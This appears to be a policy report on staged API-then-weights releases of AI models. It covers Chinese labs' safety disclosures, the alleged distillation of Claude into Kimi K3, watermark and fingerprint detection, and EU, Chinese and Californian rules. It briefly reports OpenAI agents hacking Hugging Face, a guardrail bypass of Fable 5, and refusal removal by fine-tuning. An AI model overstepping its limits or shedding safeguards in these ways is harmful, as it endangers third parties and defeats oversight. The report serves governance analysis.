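Mistral Large 4 gained 13 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 between the preview and the published weights, a change that a test of this size would barely have detected. A test with 1,000 questions could detect a difference of four points.

The journalist still wouldn't know whether the developer had changed the weights, a filter or the default reasoning level. Filters are an especially likely cause in a dual-safeguard release. When Anthropic retrained a classifier for Fable 5 after the bypass in June, it warned that users would see more refusals in ordinary coding, even though it didn't have to change the main model's weights.

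Two people who have downloaded K3 can confirm that their files are identical. Someone who uses K3 through a hosting company can't check the company's copy, and the company may have compressed the model or added its own filters.

### Records of misuse

When something goes wrong with a hosted model, outsiders often depend on the developer to tell them. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, 15 state attorneys general told its chief executive to preserve all materials from the incident, according to the newsletter Last Week in AI, but a journalist can't demand those materials.

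Partner gating makes outside checks even harder. OpenAI had not publicly named its partners for GPT-5.6, so a reporter who wanted to ask the model's first users about problems didn't know whom to call.

With open weights, there may be no record of how a model was used. A company that finds ransomware on its network may never learn which model helped write it. Use of hosted models is easier to check, at least in principle, because someone has logs that an investigator could obtain.

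### How often labs publish safety results

SemiAnalysis' 3.6% figure comes from a search for published safety results on 857 models (741 product models and 116 research models) that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Arab 48 describes the method. The researchers recorded each model's release date, licence and weight availability, then searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports. They counted a disclosure only if it gave a number or a substantive conclusion about a named model, for example on harmful output or resistance to jailbreaks, and excluded general statements that the company had tested the model.

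The researchers found safety test results for 31 models, but only nine had them available at or before launch, according to *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. Results for the other 22 came after launch, too late for readers to object to a same-day release of the weights. The researchers found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models. The remaining 13 presumably had statements too vague to count.

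Baptista stresses in *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA* that SemiAnalysis measured what companies published, not what they tested internally, so Chinese companies may have tested more than 3.6% of their models. The researchers also didn't apply a main model's results to its other sizes and versions. A lab that published thorough results for its largest model and none for four smaller ones would score 20%. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking companies by their percentages because the companies name and divide up their models differently.

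No major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with public tests of its dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and loss of control. This result covers only leading models, so a large number of minor variants can't explain it.

Chinese developers have little outside pressure to publish such tests. SemiAnalysis notes that China's binding rules mainly cover AI applications and their effects on users, and don't require developers to publish assessments based on what a model can do. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of visits around China's main AI conference, describes the leading labs as generally treating safety as a compliance obligation. Labs that treat safety this way will seldom publish results they aren't required to publish.

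Official testing doesn't necessarily tell outsiders how a particular model performed. In July 2025 CAICT, a research institute affiliated with the Chinese state, released evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.AI), and rated nine of them medium risk. But ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that CAICT has anonymised most of the results it reports, so a company choosing a model usually can't tell which rating that model received.

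SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies, so its study can't show how much better they do. American companies had at least written down more of their rules. In December 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, listed twelve companies with published safety policies for their most advanced models in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and none was Chinese.

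American labs' disclosures also have gaps. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), a set of safety ratings from a non-profit, complained that the labs' external evaluators were not truly independent. Half a year later, the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* compares the situation to a company "grading its own homework". American labs publish more, but outsiders can't check most of it when the model is gated.

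### DeepSeek V3.2 and the models after it

In December 2025, DeepSeek published the weights of V3.2 with a system card that mentioned no pre-release safety evaluations, according to Shakeel Hashim's *The problem with DeepSeek* in Transformer. Hashim accepted that DeepSeek might have run tests without reporting them. Outsiders couldn't tell whether it was checking for dangerous capabilities at all. He thought V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but argued that at some point a model will be, and that a lab has to find out before it publishes the weights.

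DeepSeek had published safety figures before. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, an article that discusses DeepSeek's R1, reports that, according to the company's technical papers, its model's jailbreaking rate was up to three times that of equivalent models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. DeepSeek claimed that a "risk control system" had solved the problem. Lingua Sinica tried the model on DeepSeek's website, where that system was presumably running, and was not reassured. The figure reflected badly on DeepSeek, but it gave outsiders a specific claim to test. People who planned to run the model themselves could also see from it that they would need their own protection.

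DeepSeek's later disclosures are mostly about its procedures. Arab 48 reports that the company describes safety evaluations, simulated attacks and internal risk-management systems in a public document about its models and training, but describing these is different from publishing a particular model's results. V4 Preview came out in April 2026, within the period SemiAnalysis studied, so the firm's finding implies that DeepSeek had not published tests of it covering all three of hacking, biology and loss of control. For V4.1 Flash, outsiders have Fangcun's tests through the public API. Actualno reports that DeepSeek's policy on publishing weights refers to an internally documented safety margin, so the public may learn that a margin exists but not how large it is.

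### Did Moonshot train Kimi K3 on Claude's answers?

Soon after Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July, people shared a screenshot in which the model called itself Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety group Redwood Research, analysed K3's answers statistically and found that it did so in a significant share of them, according to the Russian news site The Insider. This is suggestive but weak evidence that Moonshot deliberately copied Claude, because a model can also pick up the name from the many web pages that contain conversations with Claude.

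On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wrote that the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3. He also accused the company of building a platform that switched between routes to American models to avoid detection, according to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*. The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he was considering sanctioning Moonshot and adding it to a trade blacklist. China's embassy in Washington called the accusation "entirely unfounded", according to AsiaOne's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. Moonshot published K3's weights five days later, on the date it had promised at launch.

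Hamit reports that some experts doubted that Fable was the main source of K3's abilities, because it had come out so recently. The dates support this doubt. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, switched it off on 12 June and brought it back on 1 July, so the public could use it for only about 18 days before K3's launch. Moonshot could hardly have built most of a model of K3's size from Fable's answers in that time, but it could have used them late in training, when a developer teaches a nearly finished model how to respond.

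Moonshot may also have used older Claude models. In February, Anthropic accused it of generating more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts.

The NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the accusation in a formal warning in September. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) says that Moonshot and five other companies extracted billions of tokens from American models. The agencies claim that Moonshot took "significant" data from Fable to train K3, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. The agencies may have good evidence from account records, but outsiders can't inspect those records.

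The most informative public evidence comes from K3's writing. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) asked three AI models, Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, to identify who or what wrote various texts. All three attributed almost everything K3 wrote to Claude. They did the same with GLM-5.3, a Z.AI model that later reports also link to a campaign against Claude. Fable 5.2 correctly identified most texts from the earlier Kimi K2.5 and K2.6.

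K3's style may therefore have moved much closer to Claude's, as expected after distillation. But Fable 5.2 may instead have been trained on writing by the older Kimi models and none by K3, and so attributed K3's text to the most similar author in its training data. The resemblance also doesn't show which Claude model K3 learned from, or whether Moonshot collected the text itself. The test used K3's outputs, so anyone could have run one like it through the API before 27 July.

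The Decoder suggests that K3's weakness in hacking and mathematics could be another sign of distillation. Fable 5's filters block most advanced hacking, so K3 would have learned little about hacking from its answers. But a model trained without distillation could have the same weaknesses.

With the weights, a researcher can run a more direct test by calculating how likely K3 is to write each word of a text that Claude wrote. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, use this idea to estimate whether a suspect model learned from another model, the teacher. They train one set of comparison models on the teacher's written reasoning and another set only on reference answers. They then measure how well the suspect model predicts the teacher's reasoning and compare its score with those of both sets.

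In Chen and Du's small trial, the test caught every distilled model at a significance level of 0.02, which means it would wrongly flag about one independent model in 50. If an investigator ran it on 857 independent models, it would flag about 17 of them. The suspect models in the trial had about 3 billion weights, roughly a thousandth of K3's 2.8 trillion, and comparison models near K3's size would be extremely expensive. The investigator would also need samples of Claude's reasoning, probably from Anthropic, which is a party to the dispute.

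Bessent said on 21 July that officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a developer builds into a model's output, and it can survive distillation. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) trained a second model on a watermarked model's responses to 40,000 prompts, and then found the pattern in the second model's own writing. The detector also flagged models trained on unmarked text slightly more often than the intended 1% of the time, so an auditor should test some of those models for comparison.

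*The Shape of Ownership* (2026) describes a similar experiment with a planted "fingerprint", a recognisable way of answering questions on one subject, in this case school mathematics. The researchers trained a model on 1,000 examples, only 50 of them from the marked subject. The model gave the fingerprint response to 57 of 100 test questions, well above the threshold of 22, and to none of the questions from the unmarked control set.

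Bessent's claim is therefore technically plausible. If Anthropic had watermarked Claude and published a way to detect the watermark, outsiders could have checked K3 for it through the API, though publishing the method might also help copiers remove the watermark. Bessent may instead have used "watermark" loosely, to mean signs such as K3 calling itself Claude.

The release of K3's weights gave investigators better tools but did not settle the dispute. Moonshot hasn't disclosed its training data, and the public case still depends on the model's outputs and on statements by the US government and Anthropic.

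### Late checks and hidden evidence

Outsiders could first run tests that need K3's weights on 27 July, the day the release became irreversible. Until then, Moonshot could have closed the API and kept the weights private. Afterward, the US government could still punish the company, but no sanction could remove K3 from the computers of people who had downloaded it.

The developer can still withdraw a gated model, which seems to favour gating, but that power is only useful if somebody finds a reason to use it and is willing to act. Anthropic and its partners held most of the evidence about Mythos Preview, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in the model's success. Outsiders who might have pressed for its withdrawal couldn't test the model.

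A late check can still do some good. If an academic finds a serious flaw in K3's weights in August, hosting companies can stop offering the model and Moonshot can correct the flaw in its successor. This is enough when the model adds little to what people can already download, but not when a single release could do severe and lasting harm, for example by helping an amateur make a biological weapon. For a model like that, a strategy that leaves the public with too little evidence is safer than one that provides the evidence too late to prevent the harm.

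Outsiders can find a fault while the developer still has time to fix it, as happened with Fable 5. Amazon's researchers got past its guardrails, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable level territory* (2026), and Anthropic repaired the filter. The fault was in the publicly available version, and Anthropic could switch the model off because the weights were on its own servers. An API-only period also combines public access with developer control until the weights are released, but this helps only with faults that people can find through the API.

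Labs can give outside evaluators a model's files before deciding whether to publish them, and let the evaluators report what they find. This provides evidence before release without hiding it from the public. The public then has to trust the evaluators, and it needs some assurance that they tested the right model.

### Test plans, fingerprints and named evaluators

A lab could publish a test plan before it opens the API, listing the tests, the software around the model, the number of attempts and whether the filters will be on. The plan should also name the results that would stop the release. Without a published plan, a lab could run 20 tests and report only the 12 that make the model look safe. A journalist who had the plan could ask about the other eight. The lab could keep dangerous test questions private and publish only their subject.

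File hashes would show whether the tested model is the published one. A hash is a short code that a standard program calculates from a file, and changing even one weight produces a different hash. After training, the lab would calculate the hashes, then publish them when it opened the API. Evaluators who had received the files would include the hashes in their reports. After the release, anyone could download the files and check that the hashes match. Hashing K3's 1.56 terabytes at 500 megabytes per second would take a computer about 52 minutes.

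Anthropic ran its final safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same version it released, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). That is good practice, but outsiders cannot verify it. Mistral could not have published a fingerprint of the final weights when it opened the Large 4 preview because it was still training the model. Testers could at least have learned from the missing fingerprint that their results might not apply to the published weights.

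A matching fingerprint shows that the evaluators had the published files, but not that the API served them. To check what the API served, testers could save its answers to a large set of questions and compare them with answers from the downloaded model. The answers wouldn't match word for word, since language models usually generate text partly at random, but a large difference would suggest that the API had served a different model.

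Naming the evaluators lets readers ask who paid them, what access they had and whether they could publish bad news. The AI Evaluator Forum, whose members include METR and the research organisation RAND, has begun to set standards on these points. Transformer reports that the forum's first standard, AEF-1, sets a minimum for independence, access and transparency. Both independence and access matter. Fangcun took no money from DeepSeek but had only the public API, while Thinking Machines named the four organisations it chose to test Inkling and gave them early access.

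Names also make conflicts of interest easier to spot. Concordia AI (2026) runs a platform that independently evaluates the safety of AI models, and it co-wrote its framework for open-weight models with Z.AI. The partnership may well improve Z.AI's practices, but readers of Concordia's ratings of Z.AI's models should know about it.

Governments can pay for tests that a small lab couldn't afford. *Red Lines*, a set of US policy proposals, would have the Department of Energy run a classified programme of simulated attacks on advanced Chinese models. Officials could learn a lot from it, but a journalist or a European regulator couldn't read the results. A government that wants others to act on its tests has to publish at least its conclusions, the fingerprint of the model it tested and the test conditions.

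Evaluators matter most for gated models. The public may never get Mythos 5's files, so a published fingerprint would be useful only to someone Anthropic or a government had allowed to examine the files.

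## Who answers for the model, and what does the law require at each step?

Evaluators can find faults in a model, but the developer is responsible for repairing them while the model is available only through an API. Once the weights are public, the developer shares that responsibility with hosting companies, people who modify the model, and users, some of whom will be impossible to trace.

Governments' rules apply at different steps of a release. In the European Union and California, a developer's main duties begin when it opens the API. China's export rules of October 2026 apply when the weights are sent abroad and mostly don't cover API access.

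### From one company to many

If a clinic uses a language model to answer patients' questions, the model might recommend ten times the safe dose of a painkiller. When the clinic buys access from the developer during the API-only period, the developer has trained the model, runs it and writes its filters. It can find the conversation in its logs and correct the fault for every customer. The clinic is still responsible for letting a chatbot give medical advice without a nurse checking it.

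Suppose this happens three months after the weights came out. The clinic has bought a medical assistant from a software firm, which fine-tuned the model on drug leaflets and runs it through a hosting company. The developer may have trained the model badly, the host may have compressed the files too far, or the software firm may have damaged the model while fine-tuning it. *Beyond the Binary* cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, and standard tests often didn't show the change.

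It seems fair for each company to answer for what it controlled and could have checked. The developer should answer for its tests and for warning others about the weaknesses it found. The host should answer for its filters and setup, and the software firm for retesting the model after changing it. The clinic should answer for choosing to use the model for medical advice. But the software firm can't watch for a weakness the developer never mentioned, so good documentation matters more once other companies run the model.

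Deliberate misuse is harder to deal with. An attacker who downloads the model, trains it to stop refusing requests and runs it on private hardware deserves most of the blame, but the police may never identify them. Because no hosting company is involved, the developer may be the only party anyone can find.

There is a case for holding the developer responsible, because it knew that people would remove the model's refusals and published the weights anyway. But a developer that had to pay for every crime committed with its model would probably stop publishing weights, even for models that add very little risk. A reasonable compromise is to judge the developer on whether it did what it could before publication, such as running a worst-case fine-tuning study.

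The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with its AI Act, takes roughly this approach. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the code acknowledges that developers have little ability to monitor open weights after release. It encourages them to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warnings to the companies that will build on the model.

### Why licence prohibitions are hard to enforce

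A developer can forbid harmful uses in its licence. Meta's licence prohibited military use, yet *Beyond the Binary* reports allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's open-weight models.

To enforce such a ban, a developer first has to learn that someone is breaking it, which is difficult without logs. It then has to identify the user, who may have got the files from a third party without giving a name. It also needs a court with power over that user, and American courts can do little about a foreign army. Even in the right court, the developer may have to argue that copyright covers weights, a question the law hasn't settled.

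Winning a lawsuit would not solve the problem either. A court can order a company to stop using a model and pay damages, but it can't confirm that someone has deleted every copy. The threat of a lawsuit for breaching a licence is also unlikely to deter a criminal who already risks prison for fraud.

Licences work better against cloud companies, which advertise the models they host and have money to lose. A licence that bans harmful use also gives a host a clear reason to close a customer's account. But a developer assessing the danger of its weights should assume that attackers will ignore the licence.

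### The EU: duties begin with the API

The AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that developed it and offers it under its own name. The duties apply once the provider places the model on the EU market, which the Act defines as first supplying it there for distribution or use in the course of business, whether for payment or free. Recital 97 lists APIs and direct downloads among the ways to do this.

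Opening an API to European customers therefore counts. The Commission says the same in its July 2025 guidelines, which list first availability through an API as an example. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) points out that the guidelines aren't binding, though the Commission will base its enforcement on them. On this point, they match the text of the Act anyway.

Mistral placed Large 4 on the market when it opened the public preview on 6 October 2026, not when it published the weights 23 days later. Calling the API a "preview" doesn't change this, because under the guidelines, later training by the same provider is normally part of the same model's lifecycle. The definition of placing on the market also sets no minimum number of customers, so a gated release to a few paying European partners would probably count too.

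The rules have applied to newly marketed models since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission. Every provider has four basic duties:

- keep technical documentation that the authorities can ask for
- give information about the model to companies that build on it
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training

A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there before placing the model on the market.

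Providers of open-source models can be exempt from the first two duties and from the need for a representative. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary, since publishing weights reveals little about the training data. To qualify for the exemption, a provider must use a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use.

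An API-first developer can't meet that last condition on the day the API opens. On a plain reading, it owes the full documentation throughout the API-only period, even if it becomes exempt when it publishes the weights. A developer that publishes everything on the same day, as DeepSeek did with V4 Preview, avoids this problem. In practice, the Commission might have little interest in an 11-day lapse by a small developer.

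### Why the most capable open models don't escape

The open-source exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that could affect the whole EU market, such as a threat to public safety or a loss of control over the model. The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). The threshold for counting as a general-purpose model is much lower, at 10²³ operations, and the model must also be able to generate language, images or video.

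According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of systemic-risk models must notify the Commission and take steps to keep the model safe and secure. The notice is due within two weeks after the provider learns that the model will pass the threshold, often well before release. The safety and security steps required by the Act include testing the model against attacks, reducing the risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the weights from theft.

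Publishing the weights of a model that could cause serious harm across Europe doesn't reduce that danger, and it makes later correction harder. Recital 112 of the Act gives this difficulty as a reason for early notice of planned open-source releases.

A common estimate of training computation multiplies six operations by the number of active weights and the number of tokens in training. K3 has 104 billion active weights per token, so it would pass the EU threshold after about 16 trillion tokens:

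10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 16 trillion

Large 4 has about half as many active weights and would need about 32 trillion. Both totals are plausible for a large model in 2026. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the EU threshold.

### Do the Kimi and Mistral licences count as open source?

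Kimi K3 and Mistral Large 4 probably do not qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemptions. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that restrict use once a user passes a certain scale or require a separate commercial licence for particular uses. Moonshot's K3 licence does both by requiring larger hosting businesses to sign an agreement with Moonshot. Mistral's restriction on reselling hosted access to Large 4 also limits a particular commercial use.

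The guidelines allow some narrow restrictions, but only to protect safety or fundamental rights. Moonshot could argue that its clause is narrow, since it affects only a handful of large companies and everyone else can use and modify K3 freely, but the clause mainly protects Moonshot's income.

If K3 and Large 4 are systemic-risk models, neither can have the exemption, whatever its licence. But if Mistral put the same restriction on a smaller model, below 10²⁵ operations, it would probably have to prepare documentation that it would not need under a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0.

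A person who modifies a model can also become its provider under the Act. The guidelines suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. For a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, enough to train a large model from scratch.

Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The people most likely to make the model dangerous will therefore almost never become providers, although ordinary criminal law still applies to what they do with it. This leaves the original developer to consider such changes in its risk assessment before publishing the model.

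Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### China: registration in force, licensing in draft

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries issued Announcement 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to a list of prohibited and restricted exports. The announcement contains two sets of rules, so some news reports correctly described compulsory registration and others a proposal open for comment.

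The registration requirement took effect that day. According to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* by the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), exporters must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or let a foreign owner take control of it. The ministry can add other cases. The firm gives the licensing of model weights as an example. The requirement also covers exports that had begun but not finished.

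The export bans and licence requirements were still a draft. The ministries proposed banning exports of six AI technologies and restricting exports of 17, and took comments until 15 November, according to etnet's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). Registration stays in force until the final list takes effect.

It is less clear whether posting weights on a public website counts as licensing them abroad. Registrants must say who will receive the technology, which a developer publishing on Hugging Face can't know. ChinaTalk notes that the form also covers exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases, and that exporters have to judge for themselves whether to report. At least two companies seem to have registered as a precaution. etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026) relays a report from a state broadcaster's online channel that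 DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing within a week of the announcement. The channel had reason to make the new system look easy, but its account suggests that officials expect developers to register open-weight releases.

The draft would restrict the core technology of a large model, including its weights, if the model meets any one of three conditions:

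- its training used at least 10²⁶ operations
- it has at least 2 trillion weights
- it ranks in the world's top ten on public measures such as performance, usage, safety or training efficiency

According to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model was thought to have reached the first threshold by 20 October, but K3 and the largest Qwen3.8 were among four models that passed the second. The third condition is much vaguer. A fairly weak model could qualify because it is cheap and popular, and the draft doesn't specify which ranking counts.

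Separate entries in the draft would ban exports of models trained on China's "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on "important data". The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes important data as information that could endanger national security, the economy or public safety if it leaked. The draft could therefore restrict a model's export even if the data never left China. Exceptions include cases where the public can lawfully obtain the data.

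### An API is not an export, but weights are

The Chinese draft treats the two steps of an API-first release differently. In answers that IT之家 reproduces, the commerce ministry said the controls depend on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. That doesn't happen when a foreign customer uses an API, app or website, so the controls don't cover such use.

| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Treatment in the draft |
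|---|---|
| API, app or website | Outside the export controls |
| Small version running on a user's device | Outside the export controls |
| Developer's own cloud servers abroad | Export, with automatic licensing available |
| Installation on a foreign customer's servers | Export that needs a licence |
| Open-source release | Export, with automatic licensing available |
| Weights that are already public | Outside the export controls |

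These answers apply to the final list. The interim registration has its own triggers, none of which clearly covers a customer who only uses an API.

An automatic licence makes open publication fairly easy. Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) quotes the commerce ministry as promising that exporters could in effect apply and proceed at once. As described, the process gives officials a record of the release but little opportunity to test the model. Developers can't use this licence for technology on the prohibited list, which would include AI for generating malicious code.

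The exclusion for public weights lets a company with a nearly finished model above 2 trillion weights avoid the licence by publishing before the list takes effect. ChinaTalk suggests that some companies may hurry for this reason. They might then shorten the period when outsiders can test the model through the API.

China already regulates the hosted service in other ways. Its 2023 rules for generative AI services apply to both open and closed models and deal mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) calls the rules for services hosted in China unusually well developed, especially on censorship and monitoring. Webster argued in August that Beijing could stop a release of weights if it wanted to, and that allowing K3's release showed that officials had found the risk acceptable.

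Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expected a stricter system than the one in the October draft. They described a move towards free release for basic models, security reviews for frontier models and domestic use only for the most sensitive ones. The draft has something like the first and last of these tiers. But for large models in between, it provides automatic licensing, which is much less strict than a security review unless officials use the registrations to decide which releases to examine.

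### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning by the developer. ChinaTalk points out that China's draft uses the same number.

The duty begins when a developer deploys the model, which SB 53 defines as making it available to a third party for use, modification or copying. An API lets people use a model and a download lets them copy it, so whichever comes first triggers the duty. Access given mainly for testing or development doesn't count as deployment.

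Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report covers matters such as intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, and their transparency reports must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and any part outside evaluators played. A catastrophic risk is one that could lead to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

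Developers must report a critical safety incident to California within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The state can fine large developers up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to SB 53, so it also focuses on developers with more than $500 million in revenue and requires a published safety framework. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, less than SB 53 does, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. A developer with customers in Illinois would have to check that state's SB 315 separately.

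Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a developer to get a licence before publishing weights. The federal review that the June 2026 executive order set up is voluntary, so an American developer can generally publish if it has written the required documents and followed its own framework.

The API-first models of 2026 probably fall below the 10²⁶ threshold. K3 would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach it, and Large 4 about 320 trillion. California's law is therefore more likely to apply to the most capable American models, whose developers mostly keep the weights private.

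### One model over 20 days

Suppose a Chinese company with $800 million in revenue has used 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model called Plover, which has 3 trillion weights. It opens the API to customers in Europe and California on 20 October 2026 (day 0). On 9 November (day 20), it posts the same checkpoint on Hugging Face under a licence like K3's.

| Time | EU | China's export rules | California |
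|---|---|---|---|
| Before day 0 | Notify the Commission; appoint a representative; assess and reduce the risks | No registration for an ordinary API | Publish a safety framework |
| Day 0: API opens | All four basic duties and the systemic-risk duties apply | API access alone probably triggers nothing | Publish the transparency report |
| Days 1–19 | Report serious incidents; protect the weights from theft | Register the planned release of the weights | Report critical incidents |
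| Day 20: weights appear | Update the documentation and the risk assessment | Registration must be complete | No new report if the model is unchanged |
| After day 20 | Continue to report serious incidents | Register further exports of listed technology that isn't yet public | Continue to report critical incidents |

Most of the work required by European and Californian law comes before day 0. On day 20, Plover's developer has to update its EU documentation, which must record the method of distribution and the licence. The risk assessment matters more, because if the developer had relied on server filters to keep the risk acceptable, that reasoning no longer holds for anyone who downloads the files.

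California's SB 53 doesn't clearly require another transparency report when a developer publishes the weights of the same checkpoint it already offers through an API, even though publishing the weights is much riskier than opening the API. The developer still has to follow its own framework, which may include a separate decision about weights. If the developer had trained Plover for another three weeks before publishing the weights, as Mistral did with Large 4, the published files might count as a substantially modified version and need a new report.

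Which rules apply depends on the size of the model. If Plover's training had used 2 × 10²⁵ operations, SB 53 would not apply. Plover would still be a systemic-risk model in the EU, and its 3 trillion weights would still put it on China's proposed list.

The legal requirements also change with the date. If the API opened on 15 December instead, New York's law would take effect on day 17, three days before the weights appeared. The company could argue that it had already deployed the model, but it would be safer to prepare for the law before posting the weights. If China had brought its final list into force by then, the company would also need an export licence for the weights, presumably an automatic one.

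Suppose that on day 45 a stranger rents a machine, trains away Plover's refusals, and uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers. The stranger has used far too little computation to become a provider under the AI Act. If the developer learns what happened, it may have to report the incident in Europe and, if patients die, in California. The developer can also improve its next model and ask Hugging Face to remove the files. The police are responsible for finding the stranger and can ask the machine's owner for records.
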